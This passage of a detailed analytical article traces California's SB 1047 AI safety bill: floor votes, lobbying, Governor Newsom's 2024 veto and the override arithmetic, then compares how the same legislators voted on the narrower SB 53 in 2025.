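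### Min's missing vote

Min's missing vote on SB 1047 looks more like a choice than an accident. He was present that morning, since Bradford had announced 31 to 9 on the street design bill, which accounts for all 40 senators. Bradford announced 39 to 0 on SB 1006, an electricity bill that came immediately before SB 1047. Min could have been the one senator who missed that vote, and he could still have been out of the room for the next. But another senator added an aye to SB 1047 after the announcement, and Min did not.

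Min had supported the bill in the Judiciary Committee in April. By August he was the Democratic candidate for Katie Porter's seat in Congress, in a competitive Orange County district. Porter had not signed the letter asking Newsom for a veto, whereas Evan Low and Luz Rivas in the Assembly were hoping to succeed people who had publicly opposed the bill. Min may have wanted to avoid giving either side something to use against him, but he gave no reason on the floor.

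## From the Senate floor to the governor's desk and the veto

According to FastDemocracy's log, the Senate sent SB 1047 for enrolment on 29 August, and the enrolled text is dated 3 September. The bill reached Governor Newsom at 3 p.m. on 9 September, 11 days after the Senate's vote. He vetoed it on Sunday, 29 September, a day before his deadline.

### When the governor had the bill

The bill reached Governor Newsom's desk on the afternoon of 9 September, although press coverage had described it as there, or on its way there, since 29 August. Capitol Weekly's *A primer* explains that a governor can sign or veto a bill only after the legislature has "presented" it, which means that he has the actual document before him. Senator Scott Wiener's office was more exact than the press on the day of the Senate vote, saying that the bill "heads next to the Governor". When the California Chamber of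 Commerce asked Newsom on 6 September to veto the bill, he had not yet received it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on 9 September, before the bill arrived that afternoon, that it "now sits" on his desk.

The delay shortened Newsom's time to decide, leaving him 21 days. A California governor usually has 12 days from presentation, which would have given Newsom until 21 September. A different rule covers bills that the legislature passes before 1 September in the second year of its two-year session and that are in the governor's possession on or after that date. The deadline for those is 30 September, whenever they arrive. California Globe quotes both rules and notes that a bill becomes law without a signature if the governor misses the deadline.

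### What he said while deciding

Newsom discussed the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He was trying to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and he called some of the other AI bills before him "more surgical". The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that he was also mindful of a chilling effect on open-source developers, which he said he was "processing".

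Backstage, Newsom had listened to two leaders in the field argue for and against signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He told the newspaper that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system" and was the kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been half joking, but the remark gave anyone trying to influence his decision a reason to keep calling.

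### The lobbying in September

The California Chamber of Commerce's letter of 6 September, *Request for Veto* (2024), carried the names of 14 business groups. It repeated much of the August floor alert, including the engine comparison. It also quoted Newsom's warning, from a Berkeley symposium that year, about what could happen "if we chase a shiny object". As alternatives to the bill, it suggested an executive order or a new bill the next year. Meta held events in San Francisco to rally startups against the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down".

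On 9 September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure easier, and that companies could feasibly test for this. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so some signatories were contradicting their employers. ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' advocacy group, wrote to Newsom in support on 17 September, and Wiener held an online press conference with the National Organization for Women, youth groups and doctors.

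A week later, more than 125 actors, directors and musicians urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. "We voted for you," they wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). They also thanked him for signing bills that protected performers from unauthorised digital copies.

Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023, CalMatters found. Of that, $9.75 million went to two groups that ran advertisements against bills to make technology companies pay for news. That left less than $1 million for everything else. Google's disclosure covers more than 30 bills without a breakdown, so it doesn't show how much the company spent opposing SB 1047. Wiener said that Google's work against the bill inside the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity"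 and had mostly taken place online.

Personal access may have mattered more than recorded spending. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, noted that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor, as a lobbyist. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, singled out the investor Ron Conway, who had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. But the actor Mark Ruffalo, who signed the Hollywood letter, had also backed Newsom against the recall, and Newsom had just signed a bill restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of technology trade groups. None of this shows whose appeal, if anyone's, led to the veto.

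### The veto message

Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that this "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, or more so. He also objected that a large model would have to meet strict standards even for "the most basic functions".

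Newsom was right that the $100 million minimum excluded cheap models, however dangerous they were. His complaint that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions is weaker. The bill addressed what a model could help somebody do, and a model that most people use for drafting emails might also help somebody make a weapon, a risk that stricter rules for AI in hospitals or hiring would not address.

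The two complaints also call for opposite remedies, since the first implies covering more models and the second implies asking less of the large ones. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really thought the bill should fail for leaving out small models. But the California Chamber of Commerce had made both complaints to Newsom three weeks earlier, writing that "equating model size to risk" made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow". The Chamber was not really asking for a law on small models, though, and Newsom may have reached the same argument on his own.

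Newsom did not fully accept the opponents' argument that AI regulation should be left to Washington. He rejected the view that California had no role in the national security side of AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting people. But he wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, apparently meaning a study of how their abilities were developing.

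Newsom's veto message does not mention liability, audits, or open-source developers, although he had brought up those developers at Dreamforce. His worry about competitiveness appears mainly in a clause about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

Newsom did not mention the legislature's votes in his veto message. He addressed it to the Senate because the bill had started there, and he credited the legislature with "several thoughtful proposals" on AI. Readers can infer little from the omission, since the day before he had vetoed Wiener's drug benefits bill, SB 966, without mentioning that it had passed by 70 to 0 and 38 to 2.

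On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would help the state work out "guardrails" for AI. Li and Chayes had both opposed SB 1047. According to the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days. Most concerned a particular use or product, such as deepfakes or health insurance decisions, which fits the preference he expressed in his veto message. The 17 included Josh Becker's bill on labelling, Jacqui Irwin's on training data and Wendy Carrillo's on political advertisements. None of the three had voted for SB 1047 on the floor in August.

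### Wiener's reply

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He said companies' voluntary promises were not enforceable. He was glad that Newsom acknowledged the risks and California's role in dealing with them, and said he would work with the new expert group.

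Wiener also said he would have welcomed the criticism while he could still change the bill. He told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill moved through the two houses. Newsom's spokesman had said in September that the office did not usually comment on pending legislation, so the silence may have been ordinary practice. It still put Wiener at a disadvantage, because he had rewritten the bill in August partly to make Newsom more likely to sign it. He could not have met the objection about size with a small amendment anyway, because the cost threshold was also meant to reassure startups that feared the bill would cover them.

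The political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED that people in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the industry, and that a veto may have seemed safer. Zoe Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated her view that the issue belonged at the federal level, a position Newsom had not taken in his veto message.

### How often Newsom vetoed bills

Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills that reached him in 2024, or 15.7 percent, according to CalMatters. The rate was 15 percent in 2023 and under 8 percent in 2021. On the last day of signing, CalMatters calculated a rate of about 18 percent for the bills he acted on after the legislature adjourned, which included SB 1047. That was roughly the chance of a veto for a bill in SB 1047's position, leaving aside its content and opponents.

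The lobbyist Chris Micheli attributed 30 percent of the year's vetoes to budget concerns, the most common reason, and 27 percent to policy disagreements. SB 1047 belongs with the policy disagreements, since Newsom did not mention its cost to the state.

### The override arithmetic

The two-thirds needed in each house for an override, like the majority needed for passage, is counted against all seats.

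| | Assembly | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 80 | 40 |
| Votes needed to override | 54 | 27 |
| Yes votes for SB 1047 in August | 48 | 30 |
| Difference | 6 short | 3 to spare |
| Yes votes as a share of those voting | 75% | 77% |
| Yes votes as a share of all seats | 60% | 75% |

Only the Senate's August majority was large enough to override a veto. Supporters won almost the same share of the votes cast in each house, so the Assembly's shortfall came from the 15 members with no vote recorded and the one vacant seat. Nine of those 15 were Democrats. If all nine had voted yes, the bill would have had 57 votes, and yes votes from six of the nine would have been enough without any opponent changing sides. If the two who had been ill had voted yes, supporters would have needed four of the other seven.

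This assumes that all 48 original supporters would have voted yes a second time, which is doubtful because a vote to override is also a vote against the governor. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at three California universities, told CalMatters that a governor who has been overridden tends to veto more bills, especially those by members who voted against him. Kousser thought many legislators were content to let the governor kill a bill so that they did not have to.

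SB 1047 was also in a weaker position than most of the bills Newsom vetoed that year. Of those 189 bills, 170 had passed both houses by more than two-thirds, and about 96 percent had done so in at least one. SB 1047 was therefore one of 11 or 12 that had passed by that margin in one house but not the other.

### "Consideration of Governor's veto pending"

The last entry in the bill's log, dated 29 September, reads "Consideration of Governor's veto pending". This is a routine phrase and does not by itself mean that a vote was coming. The state constitution requires the house where a bill began to enter the governor's objections in its journal and "proceed to reconsider it", according to the text in Justia's *California Constitution*. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), an agenda for 8 October, accordingly lists SB 1047 as item 62, with the question whether it should become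 law despite those objections. The agenda prints the same question under the vetoed bills around it.

The September cut-off for passing bills did not apply to vetoed ones. The legislature's rules allowed 60 calendar days to consider a veto, not counting days in joint recess, and both houses had been in recess since the end of August. The California State Assembly's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) gives the effective deadline as 30 November, when the two-year session ended. Members would have had to return to Sacramento before then, in the weeks around a general election, to take up a bill that was six votes short of an override.

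California legislators almost never override a veto, even of a popular bill. No bill has become law over a governor's veto since July 1979, when the legislature overrode Jerry Brown twice in 11 days, on state employees' pay and on the sale of insurance by banks. Some accounts put the last override in 1980. *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024) explains that both dates are correct, because in February 1980 the legislature restored a single spending item that Brown had struck out. The Los Angeles Times' *The governor's all-powerful veto* (2021) counted 8,710 vetoes over the following four decades, none of them overturned.

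SB 1047's vote totals suggest that an override would have passed the Senate and failed in the Assembly, as one did in the 1990s. The Senate voted 27 to 12, exactly the number it needed, to override Governor Pete Wilson's veto of a bill about deporting immigrant prisoners, but the Assembly declined to do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wilson's Veto of Deportation Bill Stands as Override Fails*.

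In October 2024, Wiener said of another vetoed bill, SB 966, that the legislature should be willing to override a veto from time to time. Although SB 966 had far more votes in both houses than an override requires, he did not ask for one. "Veto overrides just don't happen," he told CalMatters. The following year, he introduced a new AI safety bill, SB 53.

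## How the same legislators voted on SB 53 in 2025

The Assembly passed Senator Scott Wiener's second AI safety bill, SB 53, by 59 votes to 7 on the night of 12 September 2025. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. More than two-thirds of each house voted for SB 53, while SB 1047 had reached that level only in the Senate.

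Fifty-five Assembly members were in office for both votes, so their votes on SB 53 give some evidence of what their 2024 votes meant. The evidence is limited because SB 53 required much less of AI companies, and a member could vote for it and still think SB 1047 was a bad bill.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). MultiState (2025) puts the thresholds at $500 million in revenue for a large developer, and at 50 people injured or $1 billion in damage for a catastrophe. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, and the law keeps SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute. But it does not include a general duty of reasonable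 care, a ban on releasing dangerous models, a shutdown requirement or compulsory audits, although one draft would have required audits from 2030. The Department of Technology will advise legislators on changing the law's scope, according to the Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its computing threshold by regulation.

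### How Assembly members moved

The table shows each member's votes in 2024 and 2025, using the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025).

| Vote on SB 1047, August 2024 | Yes on SB 53 | No | No vote recorded | Had left the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, yes (46) | 31 members | – | Gabriel, McKinnor, Ramos | 12 members |
| Democrats, no (7) | Irwin, Petrie-Norris, Valencia | – | Bains | Low, McCarty, Luz Rivas |
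| Democrats, no vote recorded (9) | Boerner, Nguyen, Ortega, Quirk-Silva | – | Jackson | Wendy Carrillo, Cervantes, Freddie Rodriguez, Villapudua |
| Republicans, yes (2) | – | – | – | Mathis, Waldron |
| Republicans, no (9) | Dixon, Sanchez | Hoover, Wallis | Alanis, Davies, Joe Patterson, Ta | Jim Patterson |
| Republicans, no vote recorded (6) | – | – | Chen, Flora, Gallagher, Lackey | Megan Dahle, Essayli |
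| Not in the Assembly in August 2024 (25) | 17 Democrats; Republicans Jeff Gonzalez and Johnson | Republicans DeMaio, Ellis, Hadwick, Macedo and Tangipa | Republican Castillo | – |

Some surnames are misleading. The Carrillo who voted for SB 53 is Juan Carrillo, who also voted for SB 1047. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) identifies the two Rodriguezes as Celeste and Michelle, both new members.

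No Democrat voted against SB 53. Of the nine Democrats still in the Assembly who had not voted for SB 1047, seven voted for SB 53. Ortega, one of the seven, probably had not changed her mind, since she missed the SB 1047 vote because she was ill. The other six changed their recorded position, and none seems to have explained why in public.

Earlier on the night of the SB 53 vote, the Assembly passed SB 63, a transport bill that was also Wiener's, by 46 to 20. Irwin, Petrie-Norris, Valencia and Bains, the four returning Democrats who had voted no on SB 1047, had no vote recorded on SB 63, though all four voted on the next bill. Greater loyalty to their party or to Wiener therefore does not by itself explain why three of them voted for SB 53.

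SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, so Irwin's vote fits the guess that she favoured disclosure but not the rest of SB 1047. Petrie-Norris and Valencia may have reasoned the same way, but there is less evidence for this because neither had written a bill like Irwin's training-data law.

Orange County changed more than anywhere else. None of its eight members had voted for SB 1047. All eight were still in office in 2025, when none voted against SB 53 and five voted for it: the Democrats Petrie-Norris, Valencia and Quirk-Silva and the Republicans Dixon and Sanchez. If local business or conversations among colleagues had united the county's members in 2024, neither kept them united against SB 53.

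### Bains, Jackson and the other missing votes

Bains's missing vote on SB 53 is harder to interpret. She has said that she withholds votes on bills the author can still fix, but that doesn't explain this one, because SB 53 came up in the last hours of the session. She also wasn't avoiding no votes that night, since a few hours later she was the only Democrat to vote against AB 699, an elections bill. Her missing vote therefore looks like a milder objection than her no vote on SB 1047 in 2024, if it was an objection at all.

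Jackson, who had criticised abstaining, again had no vote recorded. He, Bains, Gabriel and Ramos all had votes recorded on the bills immediately before and after SB 53. McKinnor had none on either, so she may well have been out of the room. Gabriel, McKinnor and Ramos had all voted for SB 1047, so it would be odd if they had objected to SB 53, which required less. They seem at least as likely to have missed the vote by mistake, although all three voted on another bill soon afterwards and could have asked to add a vote on SB 53.

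The provisional Assembly count on SB 53 was 45 to 7, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* still gives that figure. Members then added 14 votes, all of them ayes, which made the final count 59 to 7. They had also added 14 votes on SB 1047 in 2024, but those split evenly between ayes and noes.

### What the Assembly's Republicans did

Of the 20 Assembly Republicans, four voted for SB 53, seven voted against it, and nine had no vote recorded. All 20 voted against SB 63 and against SB 42, a bill on public financing of campaigns, so AI safety again divided the party more than an ordinary Democratic bill did.

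Five of the seven noes came from members who had not been in the Assembly in 2024. Among the 12 Republicans who had, the noes fell from eight to two. Only Dixon and Sanchez switched from no to yes, while Davies, Joe Patterson, Ta and Alanis went from no to no vote recorded. Davies, Patterson and Ta had votes recorded on the bills just before and after SB 53, and since not voting can be a mild form of opposition, it would be generous to count them as converts. Alanis had a vote recorded on the bill before SB 53 but not on the one after.

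Dixon, Hoover and Joe Patterson sat together on the privacy committee in 2024 and voted alike on SB 1047, both there and on the floor. On SB 53, Dixon voted yes, Hoover voted no and Patterson did not vote. Hoover's objection evidently went beyond SB 1047's liability rules and shutdown duty, since he also opposed SB 53, which had neither. The same is true of Wallis, the other returning Republican who voted no on both bills. Dixon's votes are what one would expect if she objected mainly to those provisions, though she does not appear to have given that as her reason.

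### The Senate

Senators voted on SB 53 twice. On 28 May 2025 they passed an early version 37 to 0, with three Democrats not voting, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That version dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, and a spring committee analysis listed no opponents. Seven of the nine senators who had voted no on SB 1047 were still in the Senate, and all seven voted yes: Josh Becker and the Republicans Marie Alvarado-Gil, Shannon Grove, Brian Jones, Roger Niello, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Kelly Seyarto.

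Five people who had been in the Assembly for SB 1047 were now senators.

| Senator | SB 1047 in the Assembly, 2024 | Early SB 53 in the Senate, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Grayson (D) | Yes | Yes |
| Akilah Weber Pierson (D) | Yes | Yes |
| Eloise Gómez Reyes (D) | Yes | No vote recorded |
| Sabrina Cervantes (D) | No vote recorded (ill) | No vote recorded |
| Megan Dahle (R) | No vote recorded | Yes |

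Cervantes had voted for SB 53 in committee in March. Dahle had no vote recorded in the Appropriations Committee on 23 May and voted yes on the floor five days later.

The September vote is the fairer comparison with SB 1047 because the bill was much stronger by then. LegiScan and the California State Senate give only totals for that vote, so they don't show how Becker or anyone else in the table voted. At least five senators must have switched from yes in May to no in September, because there were eight noes and only three senators had not voted yes in May. Most or all of the eight were probably Republicans, since SB 42, which every Assembly Republican opposed, had the same 29 to 8 vote in the Senate.

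If that is right, opposition in the Senate barely changed between the two years, falling from nine noes to eight. Nearly all Senate Democrats had already voted for SB 1047, so SB 53 could gain few Democratic votes, and Scott Wilk, the only Republican senator who had supported SB 1047, had left the Senate.

Becker's May vote for SB 53 is weak evidence about his position on SB 1047, since nobody opposed that early version of SB 53. His later comments are more useful. In the California State Senate's *Becker helps lead the way for AI controls*, published after a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, he argues that California can set standards for other states to follow. This makes it less likely that he voted against SB 1047 because he thought AI regulation should be left to the federal government, unless he changed his mind between the vote and the article.

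### Why the votes moved

SB 53 received 11 more ayes in the Assembly than SB 1047. Six of these came from the 55 members who were in office for both votes, who cast 34 ayes in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The other five came from turnover. The 24 members who left had cast 14 ayes, and the 25 who filled their seats and one vacant seat cast 19. All 17 new Democrats voted yes, but new members also cast most of the noes.

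The returning members' votes are harder to explain. Between the two votes, the bill became narrower, the experts Newsom appointed after his veto issued their report, some AI companies changed their positions, and AI models improved. All of these developments could have influenced every legislator, so a roll call can't show which one persuaded Irwin or Dixon.

The narrower bill is still the best supported of these explanations, partly because opposition to SB 53 appeared as its requirements for developers grew during 2025. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, which had been divided on SB 1047, approved SB 53 by 12 to 0 on 1 July, before Wiener added the duty to publish a safety protocol. The bill then drew one no vote in each of two Assembly committees, followed by seven on the Assembly floor and eight in the Senate. Better AI models and friendlier companies should have increased support over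 those months.

Senate Republicans went from open support for SB 53 in May 2025, when all ten voted yes, to open opposition in under four months, and the new duties are the obvious reason. Another possible explanation is that they tend to let a bill through in May and oppose it at the end of the session, as they did with SB 1047 even though it had become milder. But most of them had probably withheld their votes on SB 1047 in May 2024, so their shift on SB 53 was a bigger change than waiting to see the final text.

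The expert report's effect on the vote is hard to separate from the effect of the bill's text, because the report helped shape the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) presents SB 53 as a follow-up to the veto and to the working group Newsom set up after it. Two of that group's three leaders had opposed SB 1047. A Democrat who had voted no in 2024 could therefore support SB 53 without admitting a mistake, and could reasonably expect Newsom to sign it. These considerations may have mattered a good deal, but the roll call doesn't show whether a legislator voted yes because of them or because the text was narrower.

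Wiener could also tell members that the industry had less to lose. In a release, his office described SB 53 as writing into law safety practices that several California developers had already adopted. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified approval, endorsed SB 53 four days before the Assembly voted. The presence of AI companies in members' own districts doesn't explain most of the changed votes. Those companies are concentrated in the Bay Area, but apart from Ortega, the members who moved to yes came from Orange County, San Diego County, Ventura County and the Sacramento area. Low, the only Bay Area member who had voted no in 2024, had left. The industry's positions may still have counted, since companies and trade groups lobby members from everywhere.

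The votes on SB 53 don't show whether some Democrats opposed SB 1047 because they were running for other offices. Luz Rivas and Dave Min had gone to Congress, McCarty had become mayor of Sacramento, and Low had lost his race for Congress, so none of the four could vote on SB 53.
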